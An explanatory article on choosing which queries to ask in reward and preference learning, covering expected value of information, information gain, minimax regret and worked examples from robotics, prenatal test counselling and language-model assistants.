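# Decision-relevant query selection in reward and preference learning

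## When a question matters to a decision

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system estimates what people want from their answers, choices or demonstrations instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The system may ask a person to rate an outcome or to say which of two behaviours is better. It uses the answers to these queries to build a reward function, which scores states or outcomes by how much the person wants them. People answer slowly and their time costs money, so researchers have worked hard on how to choose queries. Some hold that a query is worth asking only if its answer could change what the system does.

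*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a small example. A robot fetches food for a person on a grid that contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. It has four moves and cannot pass through walls. More food is always better, but the robot can only learn how much the person likes each kind by asking for ratings. Given the walls and the four moves, only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so they differ only in the apple and the corn. Ratings of those two foods are enough to choose between the routes, whereas a learner built to know every taste equally well would ask about all four.

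After those two ratings, the robot can choose correctly, but it can't tell how much the person will enjoy the meal because it never asked about the cherry. It would also have no information about the pear if someone removed a wall and made the pear an option.

### Returns, and what cancels out of them

The usual formal model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which describes acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the puzzle, a state is the robot's square and the remaining foods, and an action is a step in some direction. A policy π is a rule for what to do in each state, so each of the two routes is a policy.

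The return of a policy is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

G(π) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

One can also add the same rewards up state by state. Let f(π, s) stand for the expected number of visits to state s under policy π, with later visits discounted. These numbers are the policy's visitation frequencies, and the return is their product with the rewards, summed over all states:

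G(π) = Σ f(π, s) · r(s)

This form separates what the robot can find out alone from what it has to ask. The frequencies depend only on the environment and the policy, so the robot can estimate them by running the policy in simulation. Only the rewards have to come from a person. To choose between two policies the robot needs just the difference of their returns:

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ [f(π₁, s) − f(π₂, s)] · r(s)

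If both policies visit a state equally often, the bracket is zero and that state's reward drops out, however large it is. For example, without discounting, if one route collects the cherry and the apple and the other collects the cherry and the corn, the difference in their returns is r(apple) − r(corn). It is the same whether the cherry is worth 1 or 1,000. The pear's reward also drops out because neither route collects it.

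"Equally often" has to take timing into account. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one route reaches the cherry after two steps, the other after three. The cherry's value is then weighted by 0.81 on one route and 0.729 on the other, so 0.081 of it remains in the difference between them. For a cherry worth 100 points, that is about 8 points, possibly more than the gap between the apple and the corn. The cancellation also holds only between the policies under comparison. If a third route skipped the cherry, the cherry's value would matter again. Whether that value can be ignored therefore depends on having the right list of plausibly optimal policies, meaning those that are best under some reward the learner still considers credible.

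### From answers to a policy

Most methods in this field repeat the same loop. The learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every reward function in its hypothesis space, the set of candidate reward functions. It scores the available queries with an acquisition function and asks the one with the highest score. After the person answers, the learner multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability of that answer if the reward function were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. These updated probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next query.

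When the budget runs out, the learner computes a policy. The return is a sum of frequencies times rewards, so the policy with the highest average return over the posterior is also the one that does best under the posterior's average reward function, and a single optimisation is enough to find it. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) state in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that the update assumes each answer is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed. The assumption fails if someone grows tired or answers the tenth query to be consistent with the ninth.

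The update needs a model of how people answer. For comparisons the standard choice goes by the name of Bradley-Terry, or Boltzmann. People make mistakes under it, and they make more of them when the two options are close in value:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [G(A) − G(B)]))

Here G(A) and G(B) are the returns of the two behaviours being compared, and β measures how reliable the person is. If A is one point better and β is 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time. If A is three points better, this rises to 95%. The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap in returns, so a one-point gap with a β of 3 also gives 95%. For the same reason, comparisons alone are not enough to distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

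Developers of language models use this model widely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that such comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every response's reward would leave the predicted probability of each choice unchanged.

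Real preferences might not fit the formula. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. This is called misspecification, which means the truth lies outside what the learner's model allows. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) face this problem in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, where they use comparisons to decide which of several language models should handle each prompt. They aim for the scores whose predictions come closest to the true choice probabilities, and add a correction to the estimates.

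For example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the apple being one point better than the corn and one point worse. It asks the person to compare them, and the person picks the apple. With β = 1, the probability that the apple is better rises from 50% to 73%. A second, independent choice of the apple raises it to 88%.

### Regret and information gain

Regret is the return that the learner loses by following its chosen policy π instead of the best policy π*, with both returns worked out under the true reward:

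Regret(π) = G(π*) − G(π)

In the calculation above, a robot that had to choose before asking anything would expect to lose half a point. After one vote for the apple the expected loss is 0.27 points, and after two it is 0.12. An error causes regret only if it changes the robot's choice, so the robot could misjudge the cherry by a hundred points and have no regret. Ranking the apple and the corn in the wrong order would also cause almost no regret if the person likes them almost equally.

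Information gain measures something else, the expected fall in uncertainty about some quantity X from hearing an answer Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how spread out the learner's probabilities are, and H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains after the learner sees the answer. Two equally likely possibilities have one bit of entropy. Probabilities of 73% and 27% have 0.84 bits, so the robot's first comparison gives it 0.16 bits of information, whereas it would have received the full bit from a person who never made mistakes.

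A query's value on this measure depends on the choice of X. A rating of the pear can give a lot of information about the reward function but none about which route is best. Ellis and colleagues criticise the common practice of maximising information about all the reward's parameters because it treats them as equally important, including those that matter for only a few behaviours. Lindner and colleagues instead let X be the difference in return between two plausibly optimal policies.

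However, asking about the pear is useless only if the robot treats tastes as unrelated. If its prior is that people who like pears tend to like apples, then a rating of the pear also shifts its estimate of the apple. Whether a query matters to a decision therefore depends partly on the learner's prior.

### Why many rewards share a best policy

A decision can be made without knowing most of the reward function because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a less obvious case. It assigns every state an arbitrary number, called its potential. At each step, it adds the discounted potential of the state the robot enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for one that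 depends only on the starting state, which no policy can affect. The paper also shows that any other kind of change may alter which policy is best, unless one knows more about the environment. The robot in the puzzle knows its walls and its four moves, so for its purposes every reward function that puts the apple above the corn works equally well.

The same ambiguity arises when inferring reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell called it degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. This need not be a problem if the goal is only good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward function,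 even though it may never recover that function. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argued in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application.

It is not always obvious how much ambiguity an application can tolerate. If the task is only to pick the best response, the order of the scores is enough, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking. A ranking is insufficient when actions have uncertain results. Knowing that someone prefers cherries to apples, and apples to nothing, is not enough to determine whether they would prefer a guaranteed apple to an even chance of a cherry or nothing.

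Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, tested how well a policy can perform when trained with only part of the reward. They took recorded behaviour without rewards, revealed the true reward in a limited share of the states, set the rest to zero or the lowest possible reward, and trained a policy on the result. In CliffWalk, a standard grid problem, they revealed 30% of the states. Picking states that the policy trained so far tended to visit gave an average final return of −93, within 9 points of the best possible with that many states revealed, while picking at random gave about −1,275. Random picks did better in an environment of two rooms joined by a bottleneck. With 70% of states revealed, they gave a return of 0.9, against 0.5 for picking states by how often they appeared in the records. The bottleneck states seldom appeared there, but the policy needed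 them. A modest share of the reward can therefore be enough, but choosing states by how often they are visited is unreliable.

### How much to learn

Researchers take three positions on how much of a reward function a learner should try to find out. Lindner and colleagues, and Roy and colleagues in their work on prompt routing, direct their queries at what can change the decision. The opposite view is that the learner should recover the whole reward, so that it can be used for decisions nobody has framed yet. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its participants compared the results of an entire system for allocating donor hearts, including hypothetical results that current policies may not be able to produce. About 40 queries per participant yielded weights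 that planners can apply to current or future policies, on the assumption that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the system's objectives. Ellis and colleagues take a middle position, in which the learner finds out only as much about the reward as affects behaviour in settings the designer names. For example, it can learn until all the remaining candidate rewards rank the relevant behaviours alike.

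The positions differ on four matters. One is changed conditions. If a learner skipped the pear, the gap in its knowledge does no harm until the walls move. Lindner and colleagues grant that their method, designed for a single environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises. Another is severe outcomes. A disaster that almost never happens has little effect on the average return, so a query about it can look like a poor use of a person's time. However, Chaudhari and colleagues found that the best selections in their experiments revealed traps and other penalty states early, even on small budgets.

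A learner can judge a query's relevance only by the reward functions it considers possible, so the dispute over omitted rewards is about the hypothesis space itself. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people can attend to only so much at once and so teach some features of a task better than others. Their method directs queries at the features that the teaching left unclear. This helps with features the robot can already represent, but leaves open what to do about those it cannot. The last dispute is about computing time. To find out which queries matter, a learner may have to work out the best policy for many candidate reward functions, repeatedly as answers come in. In one set of simulated robot tasks, the method of Lindner and colleagues took about 40 hours, while simpler ways of choosing queries took two or three.

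## The case for asking by expected value of information

The argument for asking only decision-relevant queries comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Ronald Howard set it out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He objected that measures such as entropy, which depend only on probabilities, cannot capture how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker because they leave out the consequences. He proposed valuing information by how much it improves the decision, so information is worth nothing to someone who would make the same choice whatever they learned.

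*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who can ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. Each answer can carry one bit of information, but only the answer about relocating is likely to affect the hiring decision.

### What a query adds to the return

The expected value of information, or EVOI, is the difference between what the learner expects to earn if it hears the answer before choosing a policy and what it expects to earn if it chooses now:

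EVOI(q) = Σ P(y) · max E[G(π) | y] − max E[G(π)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and each maximum is over policies π. All the probabilities come from the learner's posterior, so the learner can compute the EVOI before it asks.

Suppose a learner has to choose between two policies. Policy A earns c + a and policy B earns c + 1. The learner knows that c is either +10 or −10 and a is either 0 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. It can ask about c or a, but not both.

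| What the learner hears | Expected return of A | Expected return of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| c is +10 | 11.5 | 11 | A |
| c is −10 | −8.5 | −9 | A |
| a is 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| a is 3 | 3 | 1 | A |

Both queries yield exactly one bit, but only the query about a has a positive EVOI. Without asking, the learner picks A and expects 1.5. An answer about c raises or lowers that expectation by ten points, but A stays half a point ahead of B. The average over the two answers is still 1.5, so the EVOI is zero. After an answer about a, the learner takes B if a is 0 and A if a is 3, which gives an average of 2 and an EVOI of 0.5.

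EVOI is never negative, because the learner can ignore the answer and keep the policy it would have chosen without asking. Averaged over the possible answers, that policy's return equals its current expected return, so choosing the best policy after each answer does at least as well on average. EVOI is zero when one policy stays best after every answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove the inequality and state its conditions. The query must change only what the learner knows, not its options or their returns, and the answers must occur with the probabilities the learner expects. If the learner's model is wrong, an answer can lead it to a worse policy.

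Unreliable answers lower the value of a query and can reduce it to zero. If the person answers the question about a correctly 80% of the time, the learner expects a to be 0.6 after hearing "0". It still switches to B, and the EVOI is 0.2. If the person is right only 60% of the time, the same answer leaves the expected value of a at 1.2, so the learner stays with A. The EVOI is then zero, even though the answer carries about 0.03 bits of information.

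### Questioning patients about prenatal tests

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used this principle to build a method for interviewing patients. Their example was a pregnant woman choosing between chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis and no test for a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome. She then decides whether to end the pregnancy, knowing the result of any test she had. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. In the model, chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but it is more accurate and can be done earlier. How she values an outcome depends on the test she had, the condition of the fetus, whether she lost the pregnancy, whether she knew the fetus's condition, and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. These factors combine into 108 outcomes, of which more than 70 are realistic.

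Few patients would sit through a full interview about 70 outcomes. Clinicians had often avoided this by assuming that everyone had the same values, so they recommended testing to all women over 35. However, Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice in their model depended heavily on the individual, especially her attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome.

Their learner starts with a prior taken from other patients. An earlier study had recorded how 51 pregnant women valued the outcomes on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the researchers fitted a bell curve to each outcome's values. At any point, the learner can find the best policy by giving every outcome its average value under the current posterior.

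The queries are standard gambles. The woman chooses between having some outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the outcome is worth 0.7 to her. Interviewers usually vary p until she changes her mind and then start again with the next outcome. This takes a long time, and people make the most mistakes close to the point of indifference. The learner instead asks about a single value of p, and her answer indicates whether the outcome is worth more or less than p to her. The learner updates its posterior and then selects the combination of outcome and p that now has the highest EVOI, which often means switching to a different outcome.

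Because p can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many queries to score, but the paper proves that only a few of them can be the best. If the values of all outcomes but one stay at their averages, each policy's expected return is a straight line in the value of the remaining outcome. Two policies tie where their lines cross, and the p with the highest EVOI is always at one of these crossings.

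To see why, suppose two policies tie when the outcome is worth 0.6, and the learner asks whether it is worth more than 0.5. A woman who values the outcome at 0.55 answers yes and gets the policy that suits high values, although the other policy is better for her. Asking about 0.6 instead gives the better policy to everyone whose value is between 0.5 and 0.6 and changes nothing for anyone else. The list of crossings is also short, because the number of policies that are best for some value of an outcome is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree. The proof treats the values of different outcomes as independent, and the researchers offer an approximation for correlated values.

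The learner stops querying once the expected loss of its current recommendation falls below a threshold. It estimates this loss by drawing many reward functions from its posterior, finding the best policy for each, and averaging how much worse the recommendation does than that policy. The expected loss is also the EVOI of learning the entire reward function, so it is an upper limit on the expected value of any further series of queries.

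The researchers tested the method on the same 51 women. They built the prior from four fifths of them and used the recorded values of the rest to answer the learner's queries. With the looser of two thresholds, the learner asked 2.3 to 3.9 queries on average, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations lost 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 queries and lost 0.001 to 0.015. It usually overestimated its remaining loss, so it tended to stop too late. Its questions were also fairly easy, since p was on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference.

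A few queries were therefore enough for most women, even with more than 70 outcomes to consider. Some did much worse than average, and the largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one. The longest interview took 16 queries. The answers were also taken from recorded values, so they lack the fatigue and inconsistency that the paper describes as common in live interviews.

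### Queries that pay off only together

The formula scores each query as if the learner had to act immediately after the answer. Chajewska and colleagues used this one-step version because computing the value of every possible series of queries is intractable, but the one-step version can fail badly.

Suppose a risky policy earns x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 2 with equal chance, and a safe policy earns 3. The risky policy earns 2 on average, so the learner prefers the safe one. If it asks about x and hears 2, the risky policy's average rises to 3, which only ties with the safe one. If it hears 0, the average falls to 1. Asking about x therefore has an EVOI of zero, and so does asking about y. But if the learner asks about both, there is a one in four chance that the risky policy turns out to earn 4, which is 1 more than the safe one, so the two answers together are worth 0.25.

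A learner that asks only when the one-step EVOI exceeds a query's cost will never ask anything. If it planned ahead, it would ask about x, stop if the answer was 0, and ask about y otherwise. This takes 1.5 queries on average, so it is worthwhile whenever a query costs less than about 0.17. The stopping rule in the prenatal study would at least reflect the 0.25 still at stake, but the learner could not use one-step EVOI to choose a query, because every query scores zero.

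Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, replied to this problem by treating the whole interview as one decision process. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the true state is hidden and the learner has only clues about it. Here the hidden state is the person's reward function, which stays the same throughout, and the clues are the answers. At each step, the learner either asks a query at a cost or makes a final decision, which ends the process. The value V of a posterior P is the best the learner can achieve from there:

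V(P) = the larger of max E[G(π)] and max over q of [−cost(q) + γ Σ P(y) · V(P after y)]

One-step EVOI would replace the V on the right-hand side with the return from acting immediately. Boutilier's version keeps V, so a query's value includes the benefit of later queries that it makes worthwhile.

Boutilier illustrated the difference between one-step EVOI and planning a series of queries with an example of seven outcomes. Six are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring ones at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at no more than 0.1, but the learner doesn't know which two. The learner can choose one of six gambles, each giving one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chance, or take the seventh outcome, which is guaranteed and which the user values at 0.7 to 0.8. If the learner finds out that the user likes a particular outcome in the ring, two pairs remain possible. The best gamble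 is then worth about 0.725, just under the 0.75 expected from the guaranteed outcome. No single answer changes the decision, so a learner using one-step EVOI asks nothing and takes the guaranteed outcome. After that first answer, though, one more well-chosen query would identify the pair and raise the return to about 0.95. Boutilier's planner asks such a series of queries.

The disadvantage of planning ahead is the computation it requires. The possible posteriors form a continuous space, so the planner has to approximate V. In 2002, this took over three hours on a desktop computer for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. A problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions took about 38 hours (240,000 updates at 0.57 seconds each). The planner does this work once, in advance, and then chooses each query within a fraction of a second. The approximation also caused errors, and Boutilier reports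 that the planner often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### Choosing between whole policies

The trouble in both examples is partly due to the kind of query. The learner asked about x and y separately, but it could have asked which policy the user preferred. A user who knows what x and y are worth to them picks the risky policy only when it earns 4. That one answer has an EVOI of 0.25, as much as the two separate questions together. In the seven-outcome example, a choice between one of the gambles and the guaranteed outcome has an EVOI of about 0.03 if the user answers without error. An error-free choice between the current best policy and any policy that might be better always has a positive EVOI.

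To find the best such query, a learner would normally have to consider every set of options, every possible pick and the best policy after each pick. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) found a shortcut in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*. Suppose a shopping site can show a customer k products. It wants the set from which the customer's favourite will be worth the most on average, and it might also want to learn from the customer's pick. They proved that under very general assumptions the best set to recommend also has the highest EVOI as a query, so the learner can look for the best recommendation set instead.

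The proof compares a set's value as a recommendation with its value as a query. When the set is a recommendation, the customer keeps the option they pick. When it is a query, the learner sees the pick and then chooses the best product available, which is at least as good in expectation. A set is therefore never worth less as a query than as a recommendation. Replacing each option in a query with the product the learner would choose after that pick gives a new set. A customer who picks freely from this new set does at least as well as one who accepts the learner's choice, so the new set's value as a recommendation is at least the old set's value as a query. The highest value a set can reach is therefore the same in both roles.

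The learner can then skip the EVOI calculation and look for a good set to recommend, which is easier. An option adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one, so repeatedly adding the option that improves the set most comes within a guaranteed distance of the best set. Showing the k products with the highest expected values can work badly, because they may all suit the same kind of customer. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), a fuller account of the same work, also covers people who make mistakes. If they are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, the best recommendation set is still the best query. If they make more mistakes between close options, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the best recommendation set is only close to the best query, with a known limit on the shortfall. The article also proves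 a parallel result for minimax regret, which guards against the worst case instead of averaging.

Cohn, Singh and Durfee proved in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (2014) that no query with k possible answers has a higher EVOI than the best query asking the person to choose among k policies. This is no longer true if the learner can ask several queries before acting, because it may then need to ask which of k groups of policies contains the best one. The result also assumes that people can judge whole policies, which may be much harder than judging a single outcome.

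### Assistants that decide whether to ask

Since 2026, researchers have applied the same formula to assistants built on language models, which have to choose between acting on a guess and asking when a request is vague. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed penalty from the EVOI of each candidate question. If the best question has a positive score, the assistant asks it and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts. The language model estimates the probabilities of what the user might want and how they would answer.

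One of their tests mixed an animal-guessing game, worth 1 point for success, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. They compared the assistant with simpler rules, such as asking a set number of questions or asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough, after tuning each rule for the test. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the assistant scored 5.01 and the best simpler rule scored 3.65. At a penalty of 0.10, the assistant scored lower, 1.38 to 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, whereas asking no questions scored 0.

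If its probabilities are accurate, an assistant that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the burden of asking can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The negative score therefore suggests that the assistant overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the assistant plan for corrections. If the user can reject a poor answer and explain what was wrong, the assistant can also learn by acting, and asking first may not be worth the user's time. Their assistant compares the value of asking with the value of acting, including any correction, and subtracts a penalty for long messages the user has to read or write.

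The researchers also built a version that chooses questions by information gain, using the same calculation but replacing the reward for a good answer with the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to what the user really meant. With that reward, EVOI equals information gain, so information gain is the special case in which knowing what the user meant is the only goal. On ambiguous factual questions, using a small Llama model, the EVOI version reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 with 5.6 questions on average. The information-gain version asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. When users could correct answers, information gain scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6. In these tests, EVOI mainly saved the user's time. All the users were simulated, and the method looks only one step ahead, which the researchers list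 as a limitation.

Some researchers still favour information gain for this task. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models without an explicit signal for reducing uncertainty default to safe, generic questions that reveal little. The paper studies assistants that need missing details, such as a date, before they can use a software tool. In that setting, almost any uncertainty about the request affects the action, so information gain and expected value of information should often favour the same questions.

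An answer can also change what an assistant is allowed to do. In their survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues treat permission as separate from the assistant's beliefs. An assistant might be certain that the user wants a file deleted and still need to ask permission. They conclude that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

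### Which decision sets the value

A query's EVOI depends on the decision being made. In the example with policies A and B, asking about c was worth nothing. Suppose the learner must also decide, separately, whether to take a second job that earns c or decline it and earn nothing. Without asking, it expects to earn zero on average from the second job. If it asks, it can take the job only when c is +10, for an average gain of 5. The query about c is now worth ten times as much as the query about a.

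*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the general rule that all information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first amounts to the second plus a further, separate decision. Adding an option to the same decision, by contrast, can make information worthless. For example, if the learner could choose a policy that always earned c + 5, it would do so whatever a was, so learning a would not help. A learner that computes EVOI only for the current decision will therefore undervalue answers that it could reuse in later, separate decisions.

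Computing a question's EVOI requires specifying which choices the answer might affect, and sometimes nobody can do that in advance. De Lima and Yang point out that journalists and oral historians often ask questions without a specific decision in mind, and that even a recruiter may learn something unplanned, such as that a candidate once worked at NASA.

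## Choosing questions by worst-case regret

Expected value of information is an average over the learner's prior, so a wrong prior can make it misleading. Even with a good prior, a small average loss can hide a large loss for someone with unusual tastes, as it did in the prenatal study. Some researchers therefore want a limit on the loss that holds for every person, without assuming how common different tastes are.

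Minimax regret provides such a limit. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage and describes it as a criterion for decision makers unwilling to commit to a prior. Regan and Boutilier (2009) used it in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to decide which rewards to ask about. They note that Savage suggested it but did not endorse it.

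### A game against an adversary

Instead of a posterior, the learner keeps a set C of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far, and it attaches no probabilities to them. Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three steps:

R(π, r) = max over π′ of G(π′) − G(π), with both returns worked out under r

MR(π) = max over r in C of R(π, r)

MMR(C) = min over π of MR(π)

The first line is ordinary regret. The second is maximum regret, the most policy π could lose if the true reward function is in C. The third is minimax regret, the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. It works like a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function in C that makes this policy lose the most. If minimax regret is 3, no other policy can beat the learner's choice by more than 3 points under any reward function in C.

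The food puzzle reduced to a choice between two routes that share the cherry and differ in the apple and the corn. Suppose the robot knows that the corn is worth 5 points, the apple between 2 and 10, and the cherry between 0 and 100. It can ask bound queries, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a reward is at least some number b.

| What the robot hears | Maximum regret of apple route | Maximum regret of corn route | Minimax regret |
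|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cherry is at least 50 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cherry is below 50 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Apple is at least 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Apple is below 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Before asking anything, the robot prefers the apple route. In the worst case, the apple is worth 2, which is 3 points less than the corn, so the route has a worst-case regret of 3. No query about the cherry can lower this regret, because the cherry's value cancels out when the two routes are compared. Asking whether the apple is worth at least 6 lowers minimax regret whatever the answer. Asking whether it is worth at least 5, the value at which the routes tie, would reduce minimax regret to zero either way.

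Earlier work on decision processes with uncertain parameters mostly used the maximin criterion, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. In the example, the corn route guarantees 5 points and the apple route only 2, so maximin picks the corn route, which could earn 5 points less than the best route. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too cautious because it optimizes for the worst possible reward function, even one under which every policy does badly. Minimax regret counts a low return against a policy only if another policy would have earned more under the same reward function. Maximin can also make irrelevant questions look useful. If the person says the cherry is worth at least 50, the guaranteed return of both routes rises by 50 points, but the robot's choice stays the same.

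### Computing minimax regret

A realistic problem has far too many policies and reward functions to compare in a table. Regan and Boutilier describe C by linear constraints, such as an upper and a lower bound on each reward. They then look for the policy π with the smallest number δ such that, for every reward function in C and every rival policy π′:

G(π′) − G(π) ≤ δ

Each pair of a reward function and a rival policy adds one constraint, and there are infinitely many pairs. Few of the constraints affect the result, so the learner adds them one at a time by alternating between two problems. It first solves a master problem to find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of pairs. It then solves a subproblem, searching all of C for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the maximum regret from the master problem, the learner adds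 the pair to the list and solves the master problem again. If the two values are equal, the policy is optimal and the search ends.

In the food example, suppose the list is empty and the robot starts with the corn route. The subproblem finds an apple worth 10, for a regret of 5. With that pair on the list, the master problem selects the apple route, which has no regret against it. The subproblem then finds an apple worth 2, for a regret of 3. With both pairs on the list, the master problem selects the apple route again, at a regret of 3. The subproblem finds no pair with a higher regret, so the search ends.

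The master problem is about as easy to solve as an ordinary Markov decision process. The subproblem is much harder because it has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of a state and an action. Dynamic programming, which splits a long decision into single steps, doesn't work here because the adversary could then pick a different reward function at each step. Exact computation was feasible only for small problems, so Regan and Boutilier also tried letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This was much faster, and the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. However, any error makes the approximate figure too low, so it isn't a strict guarantee.

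*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) sped up a later approach that first lists every policy that is best under some possible reward function. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of such policies, so it is still practical only when that number is manageable.

### Which reward to ask about

Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing bound queries. The first selects the reward with the widest interval between its bounds. The second, the current-solution rule, multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often a policy visits the corresponding state and takes the corresponding action. It does this for both the learner's current policy and the adversary's policy, takes the larger product as the reward's score, and selects the reward with the highest score. Under both rules, the bound b is the midpoint of the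 interval, so either answer halves the interval.

The current-solution rule skips rewards that neither policy collects, but it can still waste questions on rewards that both collect. In the food example, the cherry would score 100 and the apple 8. The robot would ask four questions about the cherry, narrowing its interval to 6.25 points, before it asked about the apple. Multiplying the interval's width by the difference between the two policies' visits would give the cherry a score of zero, so the robot would not ask about it.

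The rule nevertheless did well in tests. The first used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the learner needed fewer than 100 queries on average to reduce minimax regret to zero, which proves that its policy is optimal. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 queries and used the rest to prove it. By the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval instead cut this to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. The current-solution learner asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

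The second test was a computing system that divides three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. It had 90 states and 10 actions, for 900 rewards in all. Answering a query takes a lot of computation because a server has to run simulations to work out the value of its allocation. Minimax regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered about 12% of the rewards. When the learner used maximin policies with the same rule, its queries covered 68%. The regret figures come from the fractional approximation, so the true worst case may have been somewhat higher. All the answers in both tests were simulated and free of errors.

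Neither rule calculates how much an answer would reduce minimax regret. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) does this for single decisions with uncertain outcomes. Judging each query by its less helpful answer works badly, even though it fits the worst-case approach. Suppose the robot can have a food worth 5 or one of two unfamiliar foods, each worth between 0 and 10. The familiar food has a maximum regret of 5. If the robot learns that one unfamiliar food is worth little, the other could still be worth 10, so the maximum regret doesn't change. Every query has an answer like this, so the robot would have no reason to ask anything.

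Wang and Boutilier saw this happen in a simulated auction in which an agent chose among 27 ways of bidding for three goods. When the agent judged queries by their worse answer, it stopped within five queries in all 40 runs. Its minimax regret still averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its true regret averaged 0.3. They addressed this by assigning probabilities to the answers and asking the query with the largest expected reduction in minimax regret. With this method, the average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 queries.

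This approach reintroduces a prior, but the agent uses it only to choose questions. It still chooses its bids by minimax regret, so a poor prior can lead to extra queries but doesn't weaken the guarantee. In a flight-booking test, travellers' tastes came from a narrow range, while the learner's prior treated all tastes as equally likely. Regret still fell quickly, though a more accurate prior worked better.

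### Comparing two paths that could both be right

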